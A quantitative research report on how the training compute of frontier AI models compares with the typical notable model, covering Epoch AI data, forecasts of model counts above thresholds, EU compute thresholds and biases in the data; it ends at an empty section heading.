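The explanation fits the data well, but part of the growth in language models' training compute after 2018 was a return to a level Google had already reached in 2016. Its translation system GNMT, a language model, was the largest model of any kind that year. The series that starts in June 2017 excludes GNMT, and the largest language models of 2018 used less than a tenth as much compute as it did.

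The definition of the top 10 may also exaggerate early growth, making the slowdown look sharper than it was. If the ranking also starts in June 2017, the first ten language models qualify however small they are, and several models from that autumn used less than 1e16 FLOP. A line that allows a jump in June 2020 fits the top 10 about as well as the kinked line and puts later growth at 6.7x a year instead of 5.0x. Epoch AI considers growth of up to 7x a year compatible with the evidence.

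The growing share of language models also affects the gap for notable models as a whole. In 2023, the median language model was trained with 2.5e23 FLOP, about fifty times the median of 4.9e21 for the other 23 models on the list. Language models went from 64% of the list in 2023 to 83% in 2024, which would have raised the overall median even if no kind of model had grown. Still, most of the increase came from growth among language models, whose median compute rose 17-fold that year, compared with 44-fold for the whole list.

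### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the gap for 2025 or 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) comes fairly close, since it compares the sizes of each year's models with that year's largest run. But its data stop in 2023, and it adds up the compute used by models of each size instead of finding the median model.

The latest growth rates don't show whether the gap is widening. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives no figure for the typical model, and its rate of 5x a year for frontier language models isn't comparable with the 4.4x a year for all notable models since 2010.

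A comparison with the medians since 2020 at least starts both groups in the same year. The result depends heavily on where it ends:

| Median of all notable models, from 2020 to | Growth a year | Yearly change in the gap if the frontier grew 5x |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.2x | ×1.2 |
| 2024 | 7.5x | ×0.7 |
| 2025, to 5 September | 5.5x | ×0.9 |

The frontier rate has its own 90% interval of 4x to 6x, wide enough to change the direction in the first and last rows. The longest available series shows at most that the two groups have grown at broadly similar rates since 2020.

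It isn't possible to tell whether the gap widened in 2026, because larger training runs may have gone undisclosed. In September 2026, the largest known run was still Grok 4, released 14 months earlier. Assuming the typical model's training compute kept growing at 4.1x a year over those months, the gap fell from about 120-fold to 23-fold if no larger run exists. If undisclosed runs kept the frontier growing at 5x a year, the gap rose to about 150-fold.

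## How are models spread between the largest run and the typical one?

In 2023, the largest notable model used 690 times as much compute as the median one, and the models between them were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold range of compute below the largest run holds roughly the same number of notable models, though the top ranges usually hold fewer than the middle ones. The gap between the largest model and the median therefore depends as much on the smallest models in the list as on the largest.

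### How each year's compute divides between large and small models

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning examined 296 notable models released from 2017 to 2023 and calculated what share of each year's total training compute went to models of each size. On a log-log plot of this share against model size, measured as a fraction of that year's largest model, every year gives a nearly straight line with a slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

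A slope of 1 means that models ten times larger receive ten times as much compute in total. The 2023 figures come close to this.

| Size relative to the year's largest model | Total compute (FLOP) | Share of the year's compute | Implied number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 1.22e26 | 90% | 6 |
| 1% to 10% | 1.16e25 | 8.6% | 6 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1.36e24 | 1.0% | 7 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 1.43e23 | 0.11% | 7 |
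| 0.001% to 0.01% | 1.51e22 | 0.011% | 8 |

The paper's percentages for the three smallest ranges don't match its FLOP totals, so the shares above come from the totals. Each range received between 8.5 and 10.5 times as much compute as the one below it.

### Why this implies similar numbers of models in each range

The number of models in a compute range is the range's total compute divided by the average compute per model. If one range has ten times the total compute of another and its models use ten times as much compute on average, both ranges contain the same number of models.

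If models are spread evenly on a log scale across a tenfold range of training compute, their average compute is 39% of the upper limit (0.9 / ln(10)). Gemini Ultra's 5e25 FLOP is the upper limit of the top range, so the average there is about 2e25 FLOP, and a total of 1.22e26 FLOP corresponds to about six models.

If the slope is k, each range has 10^(k − 1) times as many models as the next smaller one. A slope of 0.9 means 21% fewer models at each step up, and a slope of 1.1 means 26% more. Over three steps, slopes between 0.9 and 1.1 give anywhere from half as many models to twice as many.

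A straight line is also a weak test of how models are spread. Doubling the number of models in a range moves its point by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, on a chart where the shares span almost four. The few largest models in each range account for most of its compute, so having many models near the bottom of a range would barely affect the line.

Ranking the models by training compute gives a more direct check. For each year in Epoch AI's list, the next table shows the number of models per order of magnitude of compute between the largest and tenth-largest models, and between the tenth-largest and the median.

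| Year | Models per OOM, largest to tenth-largest | Models per OOM, tenth-largest to median |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | 10 |
| 2021 | 6 | 26 |
| 2022 | 10 | 14 |
| 2023 | 6 | 16 |
| 2024 | 24 | 25 |

Models were spread almost evenly in 2022 and 2024, but in 2021 the middle of the range was four times as crowded as the top. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) likewise describes a few models at the frontier and many with much less compute. It found no clear trend in the distribution's shape since 2010, but the shape varied enough between years to change its predicted model counts by up to a factor of 2. Assuming an even spread is therefore useful for working out what changes the gap between the largest run and the typical one, but poor for counting the models near the top in a particular year.

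### How the smallest models affect the gap

Suppose notable models are spread evenly on a log scale between a floor of 1e20 FLOP and a frontier of 1e24. The median is then at the midpoint of that scale, 1e22 FLOP, and the largest run uses 100 times as much compute as the median.

| Change | Floor | Frontier | Median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1e20 | 1e24 | 1e22 | 100x |
| Frontier rises by one OOM | 1e20 | 1e25 | 3.2e22 | 320x |
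| Both rise by one OOM | 1e21 | 1e25 | 1e23 | 100x |
| Floor rises by one OOM | 1e21 | 1e24 | 3.2e22 | 32x |

When the frontier rises by one OOM above a fixed floor, the median rises by only half an OOM and the gap widens about threefold. If the floor rises equally, the gap stays the same. In symbols,

gap = √(frontier / floor)

If the floor stayed fixed and the frontier grew 5x a year, the median would grow by √5, or 2.2x a year. Published growth rates for notable models since 2010 are about twice that, so the floor must have risen too. For the median to grow 4.4x a year while the frontier grows 5x, the floor would have to grow 3.9x a year.

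The same formula also shows which end of the distribution moved in a given period. It can be rearranged to give the floor, which is the median squared, divided by the largest run. This floor is where the lower half of the list would end if the spread were even, and it may not be the size of the smallest model.

| Year | Largest (FLOP) | Median (FLOP) | Implied floor (FLOP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
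| 2020 | 3.1e23 | 1.0e21 | 3.2e18 | 310x |
| 2023 | 5.0e25 | 7.2e22 | 1.0e20 | 690x |
| 2024 | 3.8e25 | 3.2e24 | 2.7e23 | 12x |

Between 2020 and 2023, the largest run grew about 160-fold and the implied floor about 32-fold, so the gap roughly doubled. In 2024, the floor rose about 2,600-fold while the largest run shrank slightly. The gap therefore narrowed sharply that year, almost entirely because small models disappeared from the list. Developers may have stopped training notable small models, or Epoch AI may not have recorded them yet.

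Kumar and Manning's straight lines can't be used to tell whether the smallest models' training compute is rising. In 2023, models with less than a thousandth of the largest run's compute together accounted for about 0.1% of total compute. Removing them would leave the upper part of the line unchanged but raise the median compute considerably.

### The largest run's share of a year's compute

The share of a year's compute that goes to its largest run depends mostly on how many other models use nearly as much compute. Kumar and Manning put this share at 78% in 2018, 46% in 2020, when the largest model was GPT-3, and 15% in 2022, when it was Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics.

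If n other models per OOM are spread evenly below the largest run, together they use n / ln(10), or about 0.43n, times as much compute as it does. Its share is then

share = 1 / (1 + 0.43n)

GPT-3's 46% share corresponds to about 3 other models per order of magnitude of compute, and Minerva's 15% share to about 13. The rankings also show that more models came close to the largest one in 2022 than in 2020. The tenth-largest model of 2020 used 1.4% as much compute as GPT-3, while the tenth-largest of 2022 used 14% as much as Minerva.

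The 15% may be too low, however. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on mathematical text, and Epoch AI includes the original model's compute in its figure for a model built on it. A yearly total that includes both models therefore counts PaLM's training run twice.

The largest run's share of total training compute did not keep falling. In 2023 the largest run was Gemini Ultra, which used 5e25 FLOP, or about 37% of that year's total. In Epoch AI's median projection, all notable models together use about five times as much compute as the largest run, so its share is 20%.

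### A steady number near the top and a rising number above fixed thresholds

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028 will be within one order of magnitude of the largest training run to date, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. They seem to compare each model with the largest run at the time of its release, because the 2023 count is 11 but that year's tenth-largest model used 1.8e24 FLOP, well below a tenth of Gemini Ultra's compute. The wide interval is appropriate because four counts ranging from 7 to 19 offer little support for a precise forecast.

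Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 1e26 FLOP (45 to 148). The workshop version of *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* says the number of models above a fixed threshold grows "superlinearly, but subexponentially", meaning that each year adds more models than the last but the total doesn't keep multiplying by a constant factor.

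An even spread produces exactly this pattern. Let developers release n models a year in each OOM below the frontier, and let the frontier rise by g OOM a year. After t years, the frontier is g × t OOM above a threshold it has passed, so developers release n × g × t models above that threshold each year. Adding up the years gives

total = n × g × t² / 2

With n = 15 and growth of 5x a year (g = 0.7), the total is 5.25 × t². If the frontier passed 1e26 FLOP at about the start of 2025, t will be 4 years at the end of 2028, and the formula gives 84 models above that threshold. The frontier would have passed 1e25 FLOP about 1.4 years earlier, which gives 155 models above that lower threshold. Both results are close to the paper's medians, although the paper uses a more elaborate forecasting method. The totals can therefore rise even if the number of models near the frontier does not.

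### Epoch AI's projections

Epoch AI expects fewer models near the frontier. Using the same cut-off of one order of magnitude, it finds a median of only 3 models a year since 2010. Its median scenario extends a growth trend of 11% a year to reach 11 models in 2030, which implies 6 or 7 in 2025. Its other scenarios have 3 and 56 models in 2030, which shows how uncertain forecasts based on the historical data are.

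Part of the disagreement comes from the counting rules. Epoch AI counts only distinct training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, count as one model. Epoch AI's trend also starts in 2010, when notable models with compute estimates were scarce. The two forecasts are compatible, since 6 or 7 falls just inside Kumar and Manning's interval.

Epoch AI expects fewer models near the top than Kumar and Manning do, but it projects faster growth in the number above 1e26 FLOP, with 10 models by 2026, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Its projection reaches 80 about a year before theirs. This is probably because its distribution has many models in the middle. Few models exceed a fixed threshold while it is near the frontier, but many do once the middle of the distribution reaches it.

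Epoch AI tested its forecasting method on past data. Forecasts made with data up to 2022 missed the number of new models in 2024 by an average of 5 models across four high thresholds, and forecasts made with data up to 2019 missed by 8.5. The method was reasonably accurate at counting models above a threshold, but the test didn't check whether it predicts the median.

Epoch AI projects that 1e26 FLOP, the frontier in 2025, will be average in 2030, while the largest run grows 4.6x a year. After five years of that growth, the largest run would use about 2,000 times as much compute as the average notable model, a wider gap than in any year since 2018. This is weak evidence that the gap will widen, because it follows from the assumption that future models will be spread out much as they have been since 2010. If the narrower spread of 2024 and 2025 lasts, the average model will be much closer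 to the frontier.

### Counts since the forecasts

With Grok 4 as the largest run, the one-OOM line is at 5e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, includes five models from that year at or above the line:

- Grok 3, at 4.6e26 FLOP
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5e26
- GPT-4.5, at 6.4e25
- Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2e25, a preliminary figure for a model still in training
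- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, at 5.0e25, exactly on the line

Grok 4 brings the count to six. Five other 2025 models on the list have no compute estimate, so the count for roughly the first seven months is between 6 and 11. That fits a full-year total of 14 to 16 and already matches or exceeds Epoch AI's forecast of 6 or 7. But most of the compute estimates are too rough to show which forecast is more accurate. Epoch AI gives a plausible range of 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, and small errors would move Claude Sonnet 4 or Llama 4 Behemoth across the threshold.

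The same list contains 33 models above 1e25 FLOP and mentions 22 more that might be. The formula for an even spread, starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, gives about 27 by mid-2025. By September 2025, the known models above 1e26 FLOP were Grok 3, Grok 4, probably Claude Opus 4 and possibly GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's two lists disagree about GPT-4.5. Reaching the projected 10 by 2026 would have required at least six more in four months, or several that developers never disclosed.

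No count of this kind seems to exist for 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still knew of no training run larger than Grok 4's, so the number of new models above the 5e25 FLOP threshold could grow even if a larger run had taken place.

### What the spread means for compute rules

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP may pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Under the even-spread formula, about 50 new models would pass that threshold in 2028, while about 15 would be within one order of magnitude of the largest run. A regulator with a fixed number of staff could plan more easily around the second number.

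*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It suggests either raising the threshold to 1e26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, or tying it to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. The study was written for the European Commission's research service but does not state its position. Kumar and Manning's median forecast fits the target of 10 to 20 well, but their interval runs from 6 to 35, so a frontier-based rule could still cover fewer or more models than intended.

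Keeping the number of covered models steady also doesn't keep the level of risk steady. Erben and colleagues point out that better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold over time. A threshold that rises with the frontier would eventually exempt new models that are more capable than those it originally covered. That is acceptable if the purpose is to examine whatever is most advanced, but it is a serious flaw if the purpose is to catch every model with a certain dangerous capability.

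So far the EU has kept its fixed threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 1e25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. A frontier-based rule would require regulators to know the size of the largest run, which developers increasingly keep secret. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend in frontier compute instead of the single largest run. That would reduce the error from one missing or badly estimated model, but not from a general lack of disclosure.

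## How much of the measured gap comes from selection and missing data?

Changes in the list of models could explain roughly two-thirds of the widening measured between 2010 and 2024, and possibly most of the sharp narrowing in 2024, but they are too small to explain the fast widening before 2020. Of the five distortions, two make the gap look wider than it is and three make it look narrower.

| Distortion | Frontier | Typical model | Measured gap |
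|---|---|---|---|
| More models on the list each year | higher | little change | wider |
| Notability rules | little change | higher | narrower |
| Undisclosed compute | lower | slightly lower | narrower |
| Errors in compute estimates | higher | little change | wider |
| Late entry of small models | little change | higher in recent years | narrower in recent years |

### More models make the largest one larger

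The largest of many models tends to be further above the middle than the largest of a few, even if developers behave exactly as before. If log compute follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected log compute of the largest of n models is

expected maximum = mean + σ × e(n), where e(n) = n × ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. The value of e(n) is 1.54 for 10 models and 2.51 for 100. With a spread of one order of magnitude (σ = 1), the largest model uses about 35 times as much compute as the middle one in a year with 10 models, and about 320 times as much in a year with 100. The gap grows ninefold even though developers choose model sizes the same way.

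A spread of one order of magnitude (OOM) is realistic for the upper half of the list. From 2021 to 2023, with about 60 models a year, the largest run each year used 170 to 690 times the median compute. A spread of 1.0 to 1.2 OOM would produce ratios of that size.

The formula also allows a rough comparison of years with different numbers of models. The last column below scales each year's gap between the largest run and the median to what we would expect if that year's list had 20 models, assuming σ = 1.

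| Year | Models | Measured gap | Gap scaled to 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 38 | 920x | 490x |
| 2020 | 32 | 310x | 190x |
| 2021 | 62 | 170x | 58x |
| 2022 | 59 | 180x | 65x |
| 2023 | 64 | 690x | 230x |

From 2019 to 2023, the measured gap shrank by a quarter, while the scaled gap shrank by more than half. The longer list therefore hid some of the narrowing, but the ratios vary too much from year to year to estimate how much.

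### Why ranking models at release doesn't solve this

A yearly maximum counts only the models released that year, so it can be low in a year with few models. The top-N rule avoids this because the compute needed to enter the top N never falls. But that threshold still depends on how many models developers release.

Suppose developers release n models a year and average log compute rises by g OOM a year. The entry level settles at c standard deviations above the current average, where exactly N earlier models lie above it. This gives

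φ(c) − c × Q(c) = N × g / (n × σ)

where Q(c) is the share of the bell curve above c. The models that qualify are then φ(c) / Q(c) standard deviations above the average. The table uses σ = 1 and growth of 4x a year (g = 0.6).

| Frontier | Height above average, 10 models a year | Height above average, 100 models a year | Increase in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of the year | 1.54 OOM | 2.51 OOM | 9-fold |
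| Top 5 at release | 0.94 OOM | 1.93 OOM | 10-fold |
| Top 10 at release | 0.59 OOM | 1.66 OOM | 12-fold |

The top-10 rule is slightly more sensitive to the number of models per year than the yearly maximum. With 10 models a year, the compute needed to enter the top 10 is below the average model's, and 64% of new models count as frontier, compared with 12% when there are 100 models a year.

### How much of the widening this explains

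The real list has grown about as much as the one in this example. Epoch AI found that the number of notable models with compute estimates grew 18% a year after 2010, or tenfold over 14 years. Under the top-10 rule, that growth alone would widen the gap about 12-fold. The measured gap widened 31-fold to 40-fold from 2010 to May 2024, so the longer list could account for about two-thirds of the widening on a logarithmic scale.

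Part of this is real, because developers also trained more notable models. The number of notable base models (those with their own training run), including those without a compute estimate, grew 12% a year, or about fivefold over the same period. That growth would widen the gap about sixfold. The remaining factor of 2 arises because Epoch AI has compute estimates for a growing share of these models.

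The database's contribution is probably larger than that, since Epoch AI also searched recent years more thoroughly. In June 2026, its database held 131 language models from 2010 to 2018 (about 16 a year) and 1,801 from the years since (about 210 a year). In its documentation, Epoch AI describes coverage of the earlier period as "fair, but less thorough". These counts alone don't show how much of the increase comes from better searching.

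Before 2020, growth in the number of models with compute estimates explains much less of the widening gap. That number grew 25% a year from 2010 to 2021, enough to widen the gap by about 27% a year, but the measured gap more than doubled each year.

These calculations assume that the added models resemble those already on the list. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues expected additional models to come mostly from less-cited papers with smaller budgets. Adding such models evenly across the years would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But recent obscure papers are easier to find than old ones, so a broader search would probably lower recent medians more than earlier ones. That would also widen the measured gap, even though the search would add no frontier models.

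### Small models drop out

Models far below the frontier are less likely to meet the notability criteria, so the typical notable model is larger than the typical model. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 1e23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. Coverage is probably worse for smaller models.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* suggests allowing for these missing models by giving smaller ones a larger share of total compute. The paper does this by lowering the slope of its line for compute against model size from about 1 to between 0.5 and 0.9. It uses this to correct its forecasts of model counts, but the same adjustment can show what happens to the median. Suppose models cover four orders of magnitude below the frontier:

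| Slope | Models in each tenfold range, relative to the range above | Gap between the largest model and the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | the same | 100x |
| 0.8 | 1.6 times as many | 650x |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times as many | 1,900x |

Nobody knows which slope is right for all AI models, so the true gap could be several times the published one or far more. This matters less for the trend if the criteria exclude a constant share of small models, but the criteria have changed.

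### When training cost became a criterion

Epoch AI began counting models as notable for their training cost in 2024, probably between May and October. Its *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, lists only state-of-the-art results, citations, historical relevance and significant use as criteria. Epoch AI's 2024 report, with data up to May, uses the same four. *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) mentions high training costs in a version updated on 22 October. The database's relaunch on 19 June would have been a natural time for the change, but Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't mention the change.

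The citation and cost thresholds rose later. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning still gave them as 1,000 citations and $1 million. By June 2026, Epoch AI's thresholds were 5,000 citations and a training cost of $1 million or 1% of the most expensive model's, whichever was greater. But in November 2026, Epoch AI's data page still gave 1,000 citations, and it included training cost in one answer about notability but not in another.

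The cost criterion raises the median because it selects for large models. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 2-70B, which used about 8e23 FLOP, cost $1.1 million. At that price, $1 million bought about 7e23 FLOP in 2023, ten times that year's median. The higher citation threshold probably raises the median too, since it excludes moderately cited academic models, which tend to be small.

The 1% rule also ties the list to the frontier. It replaces the $1 million minimum once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, and the threshold then rises with the cost of the largest runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this cost has grown 2.4x a year since 2016. If every developer pays the same price for compute, a model that qualifies on cost alone must use at least 1% as much compute as the most expensive one.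 With Grok 4 as the most expensive model, that would be 5e24 FLOP, slightly above the 2025 median of 4.1e24. As the frontier rises, the rule adds larger models to the list, which limits how far the median can fall behind.

The 2024 growth rates of 4.1x a year for notable models and 5.3x for the top 10 predate these changes. The later rates for notable models, 4.4x and 4.7x a year, may partly reflect them.

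### The largest models have no estimates

Neither Epoch AI nor any developer appears to have published a training compute estimate for a closed frontier model released in 2026. Grok 4 still has the highest estimate in Epoch AI's data. Some earlier models also lack estimates. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists as above 1e25 FLOP, 8 have no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

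Training compute is hard to estimate for these models, especially the newest ones. When developers withhold details, Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores. It doesn't do this for reasoning models such as o3, which use extra compute while answering, because their scores may not reflect training compute in the same way. It also avoided the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model's better algorithms would have made the estimate too high.

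Undisclosed models would affect the measures unevenly, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose developers secretly trained four models with 1e27 FLOP each. The recorded top 5, based on the list of models above 1e25 FLOP, are Grok 4, Grok 3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth. For the median, suppose the four secret models join 37 others in a year like 2025.

| Measure | Recorded (FLOP) | With the four hidden models (FLOP) | Recorded figure too low by |
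|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 5.0e26 | 1.0e27 | 2x |
| Fifth-largest run | 5.2e25 | 5.0e26 | 10x |
| Yearly median | 4.1e24 | about 5e24 | 1.3x |

The running maximum is flat because it leaves out the hidden models. The error in the top 5 is larger because four smaller models are counted in place of the hidden ones. If another developer then published a model with 1e26 FLOP, it would count as frontier in the data, although seven models (three known and four hidden) would be larger. Including the four hidden models would move the median up by only two places.

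The median is less reliable when many models lack compute estimates. In 2023 there were 70 notable base models, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 44. If the other 26 were all larger than the median, the true median would be 13 places higher in the ranking, a difference of roughly an order of magnitude of compute. This is an extreme case, since small models lack estimates too.

Missing data can also distort growth rates by more than the difference between frontier and typical models. Epoch AI separated the growth of the largest models' compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41x a year), more chips (1.69x) and longer training (1.53x). Multiplying these rates gives 3.6x a year, but the product grows 4.3x a year when only models with all three values are included. Epoch AI attributes the lower figure to different models missing different values. The fitted rates for frontier and typical models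 since 2018 can be as close as 4.2x and 4.1x.

### Errors in the estimates favour large values

Errors in compute estimates push up the largest values but largely cancel out at the median, so they widen the measured gap. The database's confidence labels give a rough idea of the size of this effect. If errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, a 90% interval of a factor of k either way means a standard deviation of σ = log10(k) / 1.645 orders of magnitude. If the true spread is one order of magnitude, these errors increase the measured spread to √(1 + σ²), which raises the expected maximum.

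| Estimates accurate within | Standard deviation of the error | Gap in a year with 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.29 OOM | 1.2 times too wide |
| 10x | 0.61 OOM | 2.4 times too wide |
| 30x | 0.90 OOM | 5.9 times too wide |

A constant error wouldn't change the gap's growth rate. But developers now publish less about their largest models, so the error for those models has probably increased, which would make the gap appear to widen over time.

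Uncertainty about one model can also reorder the top 5. Claude Opus 4 ranks third in the example above, with an estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP. If that figure is uncertain by a factor of 30 either way, its 90% interval runs from 5e24 to 4.5e27. There is then about a 28% chance that Opus 4 used more compute than Grok 4 and holds the record, and about a 30% chance that it belongs below Llama 4 Behemoth and outside the top 5, even if every other estimate is exact. The factor of 30 is probably too pessimistic, since Epoch AI places Opus 4 between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP.

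The benchmark method may also be biased. When Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute, its estimates were too high in five of the seven published comparisons, by as much as 4.6 times. The geometric average was about 1.4 times too high. Seven comparisons, several of them involving the same family of models, can't establish a general bias, but the compute estimates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both rely on this method. A bias would hardly matter for 2024, because Meta's well-documented Llama 3.1-405B used the same 3.8e25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o.

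### Recent years are incomplete

Large models enter the database almost immediately, while small ones can take months or years. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days but may take months to add less prominent ones. A small model may also have to wait until it has enough citations or users to count as notable. The newest years therefore start with too few small models, which raises the median training compute for those years and narrows the measured gap.

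For this reason, Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their analysis. The measured gap also fell from 690-fold to 12-fold that year, as the median rose 44-fold. If the median had grown only 4.1-fold, it would have been about 3e23 FLOP. Assuming an even spread among the 54 listed models, nearly all of them were larger than that. It would take about 50 more models, all smaller than 3e23 FLOP, to bring the median down to that level.

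Fifty missing models is a lot, but it isn't absurd. The number of notable models with compute estimates has fallen slightly since 2021, and Epoch AI believes this is mostly because coverage is incomplete. In its most aggressive forecast, it assumes the fall comes entirely from reporting delays and the true number kept growing 25% a year. Starting from the 62 models listed for 2021, that would give about 120 in 2024, 67 more than the list contains.

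Late entry of small models may explain much of the 2024 narrowing, but there is no direct evidence that the small models this would require exist. Clancy and Naugle's later figures are evidence against this explanation. They include 48 models from 2024 instead of 54, with almost the same median, so the missing small models had not appeared. However, the stricter citation rule may have kept them out.

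### Which conclusions survive

The longer list accounts for less than a third of the gap's widening before 2020, measured on a log scale. The remaining widening is about 1.7-fold a year, and estimation errors would have to grow implausibly quickly to explain it.

The finding that the gap did not clearly widen between 2019 and 2023 is also fairly robust. The number of models rose over those years, which should have widened the gap, but the gap was slightly narrower at the end. The notability rules could have hidden some widening, especially if Epoch AI applied the cost criterion to older models.

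The 12-fold gap of 2024 is much less reliable. It may reflect the large, prominent models that were added to the list quickly rather than notable models in general. The flat record for 2026 is not enough to show that the frontier has stopped growing or that typical models are catching up.

### Three checks that would help

Quantile regression would deal with the sample-size problem most directly. It fits a line to a chosen percentile of log compute instead of the average. For the 90th percentile, each point above the line adds a penalty of 0.9 per order of magnitude of distance and each point below adds 0.1, so the line with the smallest total penalty leaves about a tenth of the models above it. Fitting the 50th and 90th percentiles separately would show whether compute is growing faster in the upper part of the list than in the middle. If log compute is normally distributed with a standard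 deviation of one order of magnitude, the 90th percentile is 19 times the median whether there are 10 models a year or 100.

This method also handles undisclosed compute better, because the fit depends on which side of the line a model falls, not how far away it is. The median line for 2024 and 2025 would be near 4e24 FLOP, so the eight models known only to exceed 1e25 FLOP could be counted as above it without estimating their compute. But quantile regression can't correct for small models missing from the data. If 50 of them are missing from 2024, the recorded median is about the 74th percentile of the full set.

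A simpler check is to compare the same number of models from each year. Analysts could draw 20 at random from each year since 2017, calculate the gap between the largest and the median, and average the result over many draws. This would remove the effect of having more models listed in some years without assuming a bell curve, although the draws would often miss the year's largest run.

Analysts could test how much the notability rules affect the gap by applying the same criteria to every year. Epoch AI's database records which criteria each model meets, so they could remove the models that qualify only through training cost and recalculate the medians. They could also count only the citations each model received within two years of release, and leave out years too recent for that count. If the 2024 jump in the median shrank sharply without the cost-only models, the criteria would explain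 it better than a change in what developers train.

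## What makes the frontier and the typical model grow at different speeds?

Any developer can buy better chips, so chip improvements raise the training compute of frontier and typical models alike. Frontier compute grows faster only if the leading developers increase their spending or the length of their training runs faster than everyone else. They seem to have done so before 2018, though the reasons are partly conjecture. They can't do so forever, because frontier training compute has been growing about twice as fast as the supply of chips.

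### Spare hardware and flagship budgets before 2018

Epoch AI suggests that early growth was fast because developers had spare hardware (a "compute overhang"), which they could use to scale up until training runs reached about 1e22 FLOP. It is not confident in this explanation.

Records of early training runs support part of this explanation. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, Amodei and Hernandez's 2018 analysis for OpenAI, reports that most results from 2012 to 2014 used 1 to 8 graphics chips, while large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. AlexNet trained on 2 chips for five or six days. Four years later, Google's Neural Architecture Search project used 800 chips for 28 days. It used about 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, with 400 times as many chips running 5 times as long at 2.7 times the speed. This is an extreme case because the project trained 12,800 small networks, which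 are easy to divide among chips.

At the same speed and utilisation, a run of 1e22 FLOP would have needed about 3,000 of those chips for four weeks. Few research groups are likely to have had that many to spare, so Epoch AI's threshold is plausible. Larger runs also had limited value before 2016 because, as OpenAI notes, spreading training data over more chips brought diminishing returns. New training methods and specialised hardware then relaxed that limit.

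Sevilla and colleagues attribute the faster growth in the leaders' training compute to "a drastic departure in funding". They suggest that companies began paying for a separate category of flagship models, perhaps because the publicity justified the cost, as with AlphaGo Zero, or because they could sell access, as with GPT-3. The overhang doesn't explain why the leaders grew faster, since other developers could have used spare hardware too.

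Funding is a reasonable explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper identifies the flagship models by their compute, then uses funding to explain why they were large. Its three cost estimates fall over time, with AlphaGo Zero the most expensive and GPT-3 the cheapest. The estimates show that a few companies were willing to pay far more than usual, which explains a jump in the size of the largest models. But for the frontier to grow faster year after year, the leaders' budgets would also have to keep growing faster than everyone else's.

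### Why growth at the top slowed

The chip shortage that Sevilla and colleagues suggested as one cause came too late to explain the slowdown around 2018, since the reports they cite on it date from 2021. It may have held back the largest training runs in 2021, which need many chips at once, but the training compute of ordinary models was growing quickly in the same period.

Sevilla and colleagues also cite a 2022 report in which Lohn and Musser argued that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months because of cost, hardware availability and engineering difficulty. This is a good argument that growth of more than 10x a year had to end, but it doesn't establish which limit came first.

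Direct evidence of engineering difficulty exists only for a much later model, GPT-4.5. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for it. OpenAI had to train it across several clusters, which meant changing the software it had used for GPT-4. This may be one reason GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4.

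In 2018, training budgets were probably limited by developers' willingness to spend. OpenAI believed the largest runs then used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and large technology companies could easily have spent more. Today's runs cost far more, but the leading developers can borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for infrastructure that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $24 billion of this at 5.75% interest with a guarantee from Broadcom, a chip supplier, and $4.5 billion at 8.5% without one.

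Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, but the evidence is one company's experience, and Broadcom and Google guaranteed much of the debt. Smaller developers probably can't get such guarantees, so easy credit for the leaders may widen the gap between frontier and typical models.

Undisclosed models are a better explanation for the flat record since July 2025 than for the 2018 break, because developers published much more about their models in 2018.

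### Training compute against chip supply

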